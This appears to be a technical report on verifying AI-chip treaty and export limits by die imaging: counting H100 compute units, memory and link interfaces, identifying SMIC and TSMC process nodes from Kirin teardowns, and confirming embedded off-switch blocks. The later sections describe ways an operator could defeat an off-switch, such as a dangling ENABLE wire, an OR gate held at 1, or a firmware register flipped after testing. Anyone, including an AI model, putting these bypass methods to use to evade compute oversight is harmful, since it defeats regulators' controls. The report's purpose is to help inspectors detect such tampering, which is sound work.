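Timing tests give only a lower bound on what the chip can do, because they will not find units that the firmware hides until it receives a secret command. The image gives the upper bound, since a chip cannot use units it does not have. For an ordinary H100, the two methods would leave a range of 132 to 144 units.

A fuse reading can narrow this range, although the damage in an antifuse is very small and easy to miss from above. The reading is only a pattern of ones and zeros, so the inspector needs the declared design to know which fuse controls which unit. The inspector also has to trace the logic behind the fuses to confirm that no other signal can override them.

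Defects fall in different places on each die, so the fuse pattern varies and a fuse reading is evidence about only one chip, whereas a tile count is evidence about every die from the same masks. The timing test leaves the chip intact, so it can cover a much larger sample. It is also worth running on the chips that the laboratory will later open, so that the fuses can be compared with the measured number of units.

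US rules already require similar tests. Under the January 2026 policy, an independent laboratory has to examine every shipment of AI chips before it leaves for China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory pick a representative sample instead of testing every chip. The laboratory must have the expertise to confirm that the TPP, the memory bandwidth and capacity, and the bandwidth to other chips are at or below the figures in the licence application. Passing a performance test would be weaker evidence of an upper limit in a treaty inspection, because the operator might have a reason to hide capacity, whereas an exporter has little reason to hide it from customers who pay for it.

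### Memory interfaces at the die edge

Most large AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die. Each stack exchanges data with the logic die over a thousand or more wires. These wires have to be short, so the logic die has a separate interface along its edge for each stack. In an overview image, the interface is a long, narrow block next to where the stack sits. It contains many copies of a small circuit that sends and receives data. A dense field of metal contacts, a few tens of micrometres apart, lies above these circuits and is easy to see once the laboratory has separated the die from its package.

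The inspector calculates the total width by multiplying the number of interfaces by the number of data bits in each. Industry standards set the width of each interface at 1,024 data bits for HBM generations up to HBM3 and 2,048 for HBM4. Each interface has more contacts than data bits because some contacts carry power, addresses and timing signals. The inspector can tell which contacts carry data by comparing their pattern with the published standard.

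The H100 die has six such sites. The Nvidia white paper lists twelve memory controllers of 512 bits each, two per site, which makes 6,144 bits. The SXM and PCIe versions use five stacks and ten controllers, or 5,120 bits. As with the compute units, an image of the die shows all twelve controllers, including the two that these versions don't use.

The sixth site can be used for memory. Nvidia's specifications list 94 gigabytes of memory for the NVL version and 80 for the SXM. The SXM's 80 gigabytes come from five stacks of 16, so 94 gigabytes would take six stacks of that size. An inspector who dismissed the sixth site as a spare would underestimate the memory the design can support.

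Opening the package shows whether something occupies a memory site. Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, describes one stack as disabled on the 80-gigabyte H100, while Nvidia lists only five stacks for it. Makers sometimes insert a blank piece of silicon for mechanical support, and from above it can look like a memory stack. A cross-section would distinguish them, because a real stack consists of several thin dies with vertical connections. The difference matters for enforcement because a setting might be enough to activate a real stack, while replacing a blank one would mean rebuilding the package.

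Width alone does not determine bandwidth. The calculation also needs the data rate, the number of bits that each wire carries per second:

bandwidth = width in bits × data rate per wire ÷ 8

Memory bandwidth is the interface width in bits times the data rate per wire, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Zhang's *H100 white paper* lists a width of 5,120 bits for both the H100 and the earlier A100. At 3.2 billion bits a second per wire, the A100 reaches about 2 terabytes a second. Zhang's rate for the H100 is 4.8 billion bits a second per wire, which gives about 3 terabytes a second. Nvidia's final specification for the H100 is 3.35 terabytes a second, which implies a rate of 5.2 billion bits a second per wire.

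| Chip | Width in use | Data rate per wire | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,120 bits | 3.2 Gb/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 PCIe | 5,120 bits | 3.1 Gb/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 SXM | 5,120 bits | 5.2 Gb/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H100 with all six sites at the SXM rate | 6,144 bits | 5.2 Gb/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The PCIe and SXM versions have the same memory interface width, but the SXM version has two-thirds more bandwidth, partly because the PCIe version in the white paper uses an older generation of HBM. An inspector can infer a likely range for the data rate from the type of HBM stack. To find the actual rate, a tester has to run a program that reads and writes memory as fast as possible on a working chip.

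The limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second in the January 2026 policy covers all memory outside the logic die, including ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board, so the inspector has to check every edge of the die for other interfaces, not just the edges beside the stacks. A chip with six sites of 1,024 bits and no other memory would reach the limit at a data rate of about 8.5 billion bits a second per wire, so the layout alone doesn't show whether the chip qualifies.

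A separate US rule for memory stacks sold on their own covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package or stack. Each stack on the H100 SXM supplies 670 gigabytes a second and would have to cover 335 square millimetres to stay within the limit, several times its real size. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), BIS considers that every HBM stack then in production exceeds the limit, so an inspector could apply the rule by recognising the type of memory. The rule exempts HBM that shares a package with a logic chip whose main function is processing.

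The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the gigabytes of memory in a cluster. An inspector can learn little about memory capacity from the logic die, because the same interface can serve stacks of different sizes. The inspector would have to count the dies in a stack and find out how much each one holds.

### Links between chips

The circuits that connect one AI chip to others also sit mostly at the die edge, in rows of identical transmitters and receivers. The inspector can count them as with memory, and again needs the data rate to calculate bandwidth. The H100 SXM has 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, counting both directions, and another 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server. Lynskey's slides show 18 NVLink links, so each carries 50 gigabytes a second. The NVL version has only 600 gigabytes a second over NVLink,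 equivalent to 12 links at that speed. A count of the links on the die would not show how many a particular version can use.

The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, applied to chips that could exchange 600 gigabytes a second or more with other chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A year later, the government dropped this bandwidth criterion and introduced performance density (National Law Review, 2023). Under the January 2026 policy, exporters state the bandwidth and a laboratory confirms it, but there is no maximum. The stated figure excludes connections to other chips in the same package.

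A treaty could restore such a limit, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow it. Links are harder to cap by counting than compute units, because one fast link can replace several slow ones. Inspectors who counted the links would still catch an operator who declared four on a die that has 18.

### Treaty wordings that suit this evidence

Physical inspection is better suited to checking a limit on the hardware's maximum capability than a limit on performance as sold. A later software update cannot add to the chip's layout, but performance as sold depends on facts that differ from chip to chip and may change after the inspection.

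| Wording | What images can establish | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 144 compute units on the die | The count, with an allowance for unexplained area | Nothing |
| TPP below a limit with every unit on, at a reference clock | The count, and an estimate of the multipliers per unit | The declared design or the netlist of one tile, if the estimate is close to the limit |
| At most six memory interfaces of 1,024 bits | The count and the width | Nothing |
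| TPP below a limit as sold | The maximum number of units | Number of units enabled, clock speed |
| Memory bandwidth below a limit | The width | Data rate |
| Surplus units permanently disabled | That the units exist | Fuse readings, and the logic that obeys the fuses |

The US definition of TPP is closer to performance as sold, because it uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its documents. This works reasonably well for companies that advertise their products, but a state that makes chips for its own use can claim any rate it likes.

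Narrow performance bands are especially hard to check by imaging the die. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a US tariff on chips that have a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth within a certain range. By TPP alone, the SXM version of the H100 falls inside this band and the NVL and PCIe versions fall below it, but all three use the same die design, so no image of the die could tell them apart.

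A physical maximum has the drawback of counting spare units that operators cannot use. Counted by the units on the die, an H100 SXM scores about 1.09 times its rated performance. Under the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, sixteen of these chips would count as about 17.5, and an owner who wanted to avoid monitoring could keep only 14. For the PCIe version, the score with every unit enabled and running at the SXM clock is 43 percent higher than the rated score. The parties could raise the limit, or they could deduct disabled units whose connections the maker has physically cut, if an inspector can verify the cuts on each chip. Deducting units disabled only by fuses would bring back all the problems of reading the fuses.

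For some purposes, a simpler physical measure, the die's area, is enough. The 2025 US rule lets chip factories estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die area by the highest density that the manufacturing process allows. They can use the estimate to show that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and so is not in the upper class, although the November 2026 rule narrowed this option for some designers. The method is designed to overestimate. Lynskey gives a density of 125.5 million transistors per square millimetre for another Nvidia die made with the same process as the H100. At that density, the H100 would have 102 billion transistors, but it actually has 80 billion. An inspector who knows the process only has to measure the die's edges to make this estimate, and at that density any die smaller than about 239 square millimetres would have fewer than 30 billion transistors.

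## Identifying the process node and the manufacturer

Some agreements and export rules apply only to chips from sufficiently advanced factories. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, covers chips made at the 28-nanometre process node or a more advanced one. Node names like "7 nanometre" and "5 nanometre" once described a real dimension on the chip, but they are now trade names that each company chooses. To identify a chip's node, an inspector has to measure several of its features and compare them with the same features on chips of known origin.

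### Six measurements

- Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. A gate is the strip that switches a transistor on and off.
- Fin pitch is the distance between neighbouring fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in many modern transistors.
- Metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in one layer. The layers have numbers, starting with M0 at the bottom.
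- Cell height is the height of one row of standard cells.
- Memory cell area is the area of the circuit that stores one bit in the die's own memory.
- Transistor shape, visible in cross-section, is either flat (planar) or three-dimensional, with fins or with stacked sheets of silicon inside the gate.

Pitches are easier to measure than widths because the inspector can average over many repeats. A hundred gates at a pitch of 57 nanometres span 5.7 micrometres. With 5-nanometre pixels, misplacing both ends by a pixel changes the calculated pitch by only 0.1 nanometres. An error in the microscope's scale is more serious because it shifts every result by the same percentage. The sharpest microscopes resolve the atomic spacing of the silicon crystal, which the inspector can use to check the scale.

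### Sampling logic, memory and a cross-section

The inspector uses an overview image to choose two places to photograph, a compute unit or processor core for the logic and a large cache for the memory. The laboratory strips a die down to its lowest wires, photographs both places up close, then removes the wires and photographs the gates. A patch of logic 10 micrometres square holds about 40 rows of cells and 175 gates, enough to measure gate pitch, cell height and the finest metal pitch. At 1-nanometre pixels and 10 million pixels a second, one picture of the patch takes ten seconds. The patch covers about one eight-millionth of an 814-square-millimetre die.

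In the memory array, the inspector measures the width and height of the repeating cell. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. One of the chip's memory cells had eight transistors and was 406 nanometres tall and two gate pitches (114 nanometres) wide, an area of 0.0463 square micrometres. Ahmad and Wagner estimated that the more usual six-transistor cell had an area of 0.0260 square micrometres on the same chip. An inspector therefore has to identify the type of cell before comparing its area with a published figure.

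For the cross-section, the laboratory cuts a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through and images it in a transmission electron microscope. A cut across the fins shows their shape and pitch, and a second cut at right angles shows the gates. Ahmad and Wagner's most magnified images covered a region 321 nanometres wide, and an image of a region less than 5 micrometres wide showed the metal layers.

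Cuts this small can miss their target. The SemiAnalysis team examined the Kirin's graphics processor and found what looked like an unusual type of logic, with three fins of one electrical type and five of the other in each row. X-ray analysis of the chemical elements showed that the cut had hit a memory array next to the logic.

This small amount of imaging is enough because all the transistors on a die go through the same process. Ahmad and Wagner found a cell height of 228 nanometres in all three kinds of processor core on the Kirin 9030, and inferred that its logic and memory share a grid of fins about 32 nanometres apart. Commercial laboratories rely on this uniformity. For instance, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* covers the electrical behaviour of logic transistors from one region of an earlier Kirin chip.

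### Comparing three similar processes

SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes the Kirin 9030 with a process called N+3. Ahmad and Wagner compared it with a MediaTek phone chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes with its N6 process. Both processes are refinements of 7-nanometre technology. The table also includes SMIC's previous process, N+2. Most of the N+2 figures, and two of those for N6, are calculated from percentages or ratios in the same analysis.

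| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm (compact cells) |

N+3 and N6 both have a gate pitch of 57 nanometres, but their M0 pitches differ. N+2 has the same M0 pitch as N6 and a different gate pitch. M1 pitch is different in all three. The ratio of M1 wires to gates distinguishes N6 from both SMIC processes even without a calibrated scale, because N6 has one M1 wire per gate, while N+2 and N+3 have three for every two gates.

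The same count can separate two newer TSMC processes, N5 and N3E, even if their memory cells have the same area. N5 has three M1 wires for every two gates, and N3E has one for each gate. Trade reports give both processes a six-transistor memory cell of 0.021 square micrometres, but Ahmad and Wagner say only that memory cells have shrunk little or not at all in TSMC's latest processes, so an inspector should measure reference chips before assuming that the areas are equal.

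A smaller pitch in one layer does not make a process more advanced overall. N+3 has an M0 pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which is finer than the 36 nanometres on Intel's Panther Lake processors, made with the much newer 18A process. Yet N+3 fits about 38 percent fewer transistors into the same area than the densest version of 18A does. Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signals on the front.

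Measurements also differ slightly from published values. On the N6 chip, Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nanometres, although the usual figure for the closely related N7 process is 33. Their M2 measurement was about 43 nanometres instead of 40, probably because the wires were sparse where they looked. An inspector who relied on one measurement could pick the wrong process, so the conclusion should rest on several that agree.

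### Mixed packages and mixed cells

A die can contain more than one library of standard cells. N6, for example, offers compact cells with two fins per transistor and faster, larger cells with three, and designers often mix them. Two cell heights on one die therefore do not imply two processes. The inspector should compare cells with the same number of fins. The upper metal layers are poor evidence because designers choose how many to use and how fine to make them.

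The process can be assumed to be uniform only within a single die. According to Tom's Hardware, the package of Huawei's Ascend 910, an AI accelerator, contains a compute die, a second die for input and output, four memory stacks and two blank dies. The compute die and the input-output die may come from different processes, so each needs its own measurements.

Stacked logic dies are easier to miss because two dies bonded face to face can look like one from above. In July 2026, *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reported that Huawei planned to use LogicFolding, which splits one block between dies bonded this way, in its next phone chip. A teardown that autumn found a stacked design in the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi). A cross-section through the whole package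 would reveal both dies, and the inspector could then measure the transistors on each. Dividing the total number of transistors by the package's footprint, as Huawei does in its plans, would make the process look more advanced than it is.

### Huawei's Kirin chips

Public teardowns of Huawei phones show that a laboratory can identify a process without the operator's help. In 2023, TechInsights examined the Kirin 9000S from the Mate 60 Pro. The die measured 107 square millimetres, only 2 percent larger than the older Kirin 9000, which TSMC made with its N5 process. Its features were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than those of 5-nanometre chips. TechInsights concluded from the gate, fin and lower metal pitches that this was SMIC's 7-nanometre N+2 process. It attributed the die to SMIC from "various identifying features", and published its findings within 24 hours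 of the analysis. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* notes that the markings and floorplan also differed from those of the Kirin 9000.

The label depends partly on which measurement the laboratory considers most important. SMIC's first process of this kind, N+1, had relatively wide gate, fin and metal pitches. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights still classed it as 7 nanometres because its standard cells were about as small as those of other 7-nanometre processes.

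A new chip may be made on an existing process. According to Wccftech, TechInsights found that the Kirin 9020, from 2024, had the same minimum features and critical dimensions as the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had used its N+2 process again, although the die was 15 percent larger than that of the Kirin 9010, the model in between.

Before the Kirin 9030 teardown, observers disagreed over whether the chip used a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, from its structure and dimensions, and found it significantly less scaled than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights called N+3 a "scaled extension" of N+2, which Tom's Hardware took to mean that gate and fin pitch had barely changed. Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis later measured a gate pitch 9.5 percent smaller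 than N+2's, which contradicts that reading for the gates. They agreed with TechInsights about the manufacturer and the process, which is useful confirmation because the two firms compete.

Huawei and SMIC did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the 2025 finding, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list that October. The laboratories could work without the companies' cooperation because the chips were in phones sold to the public. They also had earlier chips from SMIC and TSMC for comparison. Measurements of a die from an unfamiliar factory would describe its process, but might not reveal who made it.

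### Memory stacks and Ascend accelerators

Memory dies often carry a maker's mark and a part number, which Ahmad and Wagner used to identify Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro. In the 16-gigabyte version of the phone, some packages held Samsung memory and others held memory from the Chinese company CXMT. Ahmad and Wagner estimated the size of the CXMT dies with X-ray tomography and calculated a density of about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, consistent with CXMT's G4 process. This check is useful because a die's capacity and size are much harder to fake than a printed label. Since the same version of a phone can contain memory from different suppliers, opening one package is not enough to establish who made the memory in a whole production run.

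Huawei's AI accelerators are a more direct precedent for a treaty inspection. Tom's Hardware reported on die photographs of the Ascend 910, which TSMC made, and the 910B, which SMIC allegedly made. The 910B had fewer cores and a noticeably different layout. The photographs show that Huawei changed the design, but a different layout is weak evidence that the manufacturer changed.

TechInsights later took apart multiple samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C, and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights also found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* says the findings suggest that Huawei was using stockpiled parts.

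The suppliers' statements are compatible with this explanation. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls. It also cites an estimate that Huawei obtained nearly 3 million TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo. The teardown identifies who made the parts in the samples, but it does not establish when Huawei bought them or whether every 910C has the same ones.

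### Legal tests for node and transistor count

An inspector could apply the definitions in US export rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, as it stood in August 2026, a logic chip is "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or comes from a node of 16/14 nanometres or less. One cross-section is enough to show whether the transistors are non-planar. Chips from Intel's 22-nanometre process qualify despite the larger node because their transistors have fins, which makes them non-planar.

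The second test matters only for planar chips, because the first covers all others. The rule defines "16/14 nanometres" by referring to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap instead of listing the pitches itself. A treaty would be easier to enforce if it listed the dimensions.

Transistor shape would not show whether a chip meets the draft treaty's 28-nanometre threshold, because 28-nanometre chips are generally planar. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, part of the US rules on chip subsidies, gives a measurable version of that boundary by equating the 28-nanometre generation or older with a gate length of at least 28 nanometres in a planar transistor. Gate length is the size of the gate itself, so it is harder to measure precisely than gate pitch and can vary across a die. The draft treaty classifies 28-nanometre chips as "advanced", while the US rule classifies them as "legacy".

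The Bureau of Industry and Security classifies ordinary working memory (DRAM) as advanced if it has a cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through a die. The CXMT memory in the Kirin 9030 exceeds the density threshold. For a stack, the rule calculates density by dividing the total capacity by the footprint. Four stacked dies at 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre each would reach about 0.4, so the density test can classify a stack as advanced even if its dies come from an old process.

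The Bureau of Industry and Security began to rely on node and transistor count because chip designers might misstate performance. In January 2025, it called the two "verifiable technical metrics" and noted that a factory can verify the node immediately. A factory or packaging company must now presume that any chip meeting the 16/14-nanometre or non-planar test is a controlled data-centre chip. One way to rebut this presumption is to show that the transistor estimate described earlier is below 30 billion.

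The limit applies to the total for all the advanced logic dies in a package, so the inspector has to find every die. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, and Ahmad and Wagner give N+3 a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, so the die would have about 15.9 billion transistors. Two such dies in one package would have 31.8 billion, which is over the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text raises the limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 if the package has no high-bandwidth memory, and the two-die package would then pass.

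However, memory can exceed the density calculated from logic cells. The largest cache on the Kirin 9030 stores 25.5 mebibits per square millimetre. At six transistors per bit, that is about 160 million transistors per square millimetre, well above the figure for logic. On a die with a lot of cache, the inspector should calculate the memory areas separately. For borderline cases, the rule also lets factories use software to count the transistors in the layout file, and a treaty inspector could do the same with the declared layout.

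Two changes in 2026 affected who can rebut the presumption. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave chip designers until 31 December to apply for approved status, which lets factories rely on the designer's performance figures. The November rule has narrower options for rebuttal for chips from designers without approved or authorised status. According to Morrison Foerster, these options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

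### Factory, date and volume

Matching a chip's process to SMIC or TSMC does not identify the plant that made it, because large manufacturers run the same process in several buildings and try to make the results identical. Identifying the company may also become harder, because SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, according to Ahmad and Wagner. A Hua Hong die could then have the same pitches and cells as one from SMIC.

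Finer details, such as the rounding of the fins, the slope of the wires and traces of particular materials, might distinguish the two companies or even two production lines. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* even reconstructs the complete set of masks. To use such details, an inspector would need enough reference dies from each plant to know how much one line varies over time. None of the public Huawei teardowns identifies an individual production line.

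Manufacturing dates are also uncertain. The CXMT memory package in the Kirin 9030 carried a code for week 45 of 2025, when the company packaged it. The dies inside must be older, but inspectors cannot tell from the code how much older, and an operator could print a false code. Inspectors can infer an earliest plausible date from the process generation. For example, the Samsung memory in the same phone family was made with a process that has been in volume production only since 2022.

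A die contains no direct evidence of how many others the factory made, but serial numbers can help if the manufacturer records them in each chip's fuses. If the numbers run consecutively from 1 and the highest among *k* randomly sampled chips is *m*, a standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. With nine chips and a highest number of 900,000, the estimate is 999,999. But the operator chooses the numbers and could skip or reuse some, so inspectors would have to compare the estimate with wafer purchases, electricity use and the factory's production records.

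## Confirming that a specific block is present and connected

An agreement could require every AI chip to contain a circuit that enforces its rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses circuits that stop a chip from running without a licence and others that report how much computing it has done. An inspector can usually confirm that such a circuit is on the die by imaging a tiny area, but confirming that it controls anything takes much more work.

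### The embedded off-switch

The licence-checking security blocks from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* are a detailed example. Each chip would have thousands of them, and each works independently, in four steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
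3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is part of its circuit, and adds to a usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so if a block receives no licence, the part of the chip it controls stays off. That part can be simple, such as a switch that sends data packets left or right, as long as the chip needs it. The switch sits inside the block, beside the security circuits, so that anyone who tries to edit one with an ion beam risks damaging the other. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks to get a usable chip.

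The proposal also requires someone to audit the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path for data and computation, and then to take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

### Four claims about the block

An operator can make four claims about a required block, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence | Area to image |
|---|---|---|
| The block is there | Its cells, in enough detail to rule out a dummy | One layer of the block |
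| It matches its declared layout | Agreement between every shape in the block and the design file | All layers of the block |
| Its wires reach what it must govern | A partial netlist | All layers the wires pass through, from the block to the logic it governs |
| Nothing can work around it | No route that avoids the blocks | All layers of the whole die |

Once the laboratory has exposed a layer, it could image a hundred of these 20-micrometre blocks in under three minutes, at 5-nanometre pixels and 10 million pixels a second. Most of the work of checking the blocks themselves is therefore in removing the layers evenly. Following the wires takes longer, because imaging a region 200 micrometres square takes about 160 seconds per layer, or 40 minutes for 15 layers.

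The comparison with the declared layout has to include the public key. If the factory substituted a different key, every gate in the block would still work as designed, but whoever held the matching secret key could sign licences. A laboratory can read built-in constants like this key from images. Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, show a read-only memory whose contents are visible in the first metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues found that a cell holding a wire at 0 can look the same from the back of the chip as one holding it at 1, so the inspector has to choose the right layer.

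### Recognising the block

The operator can give the block's coordinates, but the inspector still has to check that the circuit in that place is the right one.

The first clue to a block's identity is its position. A block that controls data between compute units, for example, should lie on the route between them. The outline and the arrangement of memory arrays are often enough to identify a large block. In the first picture of Apple's A7 phone chip, AnandTech noticed four identical blocks around some shared logic and suggested that they were a graphics processor with four clusters. AnandTech's later article *TechInsights Publishes Apple A12 Die Shot* identified the A12's graphics processor with more confidence, because its block structure closely resembled the previous year's.

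Custom blocks are harder to identify without a known, related block for comparison. According to Tom's Hardware, TechInsights and other analysts could not identify at least a third of the floorplan of Apple's M1 processor.

Outlines are little help with the off-switch, because the main version of its security block is small and has no large memory array. With 100-nanometre pixels, the block is about 200 pixels wide, which may be enough to locate it if the inspector knows where to look. The inspector needs a higher-resolution image to see which cells the block contains and how they are arranged.

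Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, used the pattern of cells to find a secret cipher on a chip from contactless transport tickets. The chip had several thousand logic gates of about 70 types. They gave their software one example of each type, and it found the other copies in under ten minutes. They knew that the cipher needed a 48-bit register and several XOR gates, which compare two bits, and they found both in one corner of the chip. An inspector could look for a signature checker in the same way, because it needs wide registers and arithmetic circuits for very long numbers.

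A reference image gives the best evidence, but its value depends on how the block's designers supplied it. Abt, Gont and colleagues at the analysis firm Semiconductor Insights distinguish two cases. If the designers supplied a fixed layout, software can search for the same shapes, allowing for rotation and small changes in routing. If they supplied only a description of what the block does, design software generates a new layout for each chip and may place the block inside a larger area of logic. The analyst then has to extract thousands of cells and compare their function with the description.

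An agreement could therefore make inspection easier by prescribing one fixed layout. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, however, suggests using several layouts and several types of block, so that a single weakness does not affect all of them. A few fixed layouts would keep some of that protection, and the inspector would need only one reference for each.

Few published figures exist for the accuracy of automatic recognition, and they come from conditions unlike a treaty inspection. *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method* (2020) reports a mean average precision of 98.11 percent for ten kinds of block, a score that falls when software misses blocks or detects ones that aren't there. The researchers made their images from the configuration data of programmable chips, so the images lacked the dust, blur and polishing damage found in microscope images.

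*Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes a method for identifying logic gates by optical imaging through the back of a chip. The method assigned about 70 percent of pixels to the correct gate and 80 to 85 percent to the correct group, such as "AND or OR". An analyst who confused AND with OR would get the netlist wrong, but might still recognise a block from its overall mix of gates.

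Neither result is good evidence about current AI chips. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 187 publications on recovering and analysing circuits. Only four covered the imaging of chips with fin-shaped transistors, which have been in production since about 2012, and none covered newer gate-all-around transistors. Commercial and government laboratories may be well ahead, but they publish little.

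### Tracing a partial netlist

A partial netlist lists the elements of one block, the wires that enter and leave it, and where those wires end. An analyst can build it in five steps:

1. Draw the edge of the block and list every wire that crosses it on any layer.
2. Identify the cells inside the block and the connections between them.
3. Follow each outside wire along its layer to a via, continue on the layer above or below, and repeat. A long connection usually climbs to the thicker upper wires, crosses part of the die and comes down again.
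4. Stop at a boundary that the parties have agreed in advance, such as the first register, the edge of a compute unit or a contact on the surface of the die.
5. List what each wire reached and compare the result with the declared layout.

The boundaries are necessary because signals branch. If every cell passes its output to three others, a trace reaches 59,049 cells after ten steps. But stopping the trace early leaves gaps. Nohl and colleagues reconstructed the cipher and a random number generator but left out the control logic, so they could not tell from the circuit which data entered the cipher or when. They learned this instead by observing and altering the communication between the card and its reader.

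Tracing connections is also difficult because laboratories usually strip a die from the top, removing the upper layers before the analyst has seen which vias rise from the block. The laboratory can use the declared layout to predict the route and image a generous margin around it. If a wire still leaves the imaged area, the laboratory can continue tracing it on a second die made from the same masks.

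Small error rates add up along a path. In early tests, Nohl and colleagues' software detected over 95 percent of metal connections correctly. At exactly 95 percent, a path with 20 connections would be free of errors only about 36 percent of the time. The researchers could easily spot the errors by laying the software's output over the original image, which is practical for one block but not for billions of wires. Torrance, James and their colleagues at the firm Chipworks traced all of a 12,000-gate chip twice and compared the two versions.

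The inspector can trace a sample of the security blocks rather than all of them. If more than half of 10,000 blocks had no effect, ten blocks chosen at random would have about a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one ineffective block. If an undeclared signal enters every block to override it, tracing one block is enough to find the extra wire.

### A block whose output goes nowhere

Suppose a simplified security block controls an AND gate outside its edge. The gate should pass data to the multipliers only while the block holds its ENABLE output at 1. An analyst traces four wires and compares them with the declared layout, which supplies their names:

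| Wire | Declared end | End found in the images |
|---|---|---|
| NONCE | Microcontroller | Microcontroller |
| LICENCE | Microcontroller | Microcontroller |
| CLOCK | Clock network | Clock network |
| ENABLE | AND gate before the multipliers | A via in the third metal layer, with no wire attached |

The AND gate's control input connects to the power supply, which holds it at 1, instead of to the block's ENABLE signal. The block still sends out random numbers, checks licences and counts down its allowance, and it sets ENABLE to 0 when the allowance reaches zero. The multipliers keep running because nothing receives that signal. All the transistors are as declared, so an image of the lowest layer would look correct. A complete comparison of everything inside the block's edge would also look correct.

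Standard software checks would flag this fault. Torrance and James list checks for hanging wires, vias without wires, and connections with no input or output. The missing wire could also be a preparation error, so the inspector should look at the same place on a second die.

An operator could make the fault less obvious by inserting an OR gate between ENABLE and the AND gate, with the OR gate's other input held at 1. ENABLE would then have a continuous route to the multipliers, but the OR gate's output would always be 1. To notice this, the analyst has to work out what each cell on the route does as well as trace the wires.

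A simple electrical test would expose both versions, because the chip would run without a licence. But if the OR gate's other input came from a register that firmware could set, the operator could leave the register at 0 during the test and change it later. Fuses that turn the block off on some chips would have a similar effect.

The off-switch design makes it harder to cheat by disconnecting an output, because the packet switch is inside the block. If the factory cut the packet switch's output, data would stop moving and the chip would fail. To avoid this, the operator would have to build a second packet switch elsewhere and connect it to the same data.

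### Targeted extraction in patent cases

Companies already extract single blocks from chips to find out whether a competitor uses a patented circuit. Torrance and James describe patent lawyers and companies' intellectual property groups as one of the two main types of customer for chip analysis. A report for these customers may cover only one feature described in a patent claim. After imaging and aligning the layers, an engineer marks the wires and components in the area of interest, and software turns the marks into a netlist and a circuit diagram.

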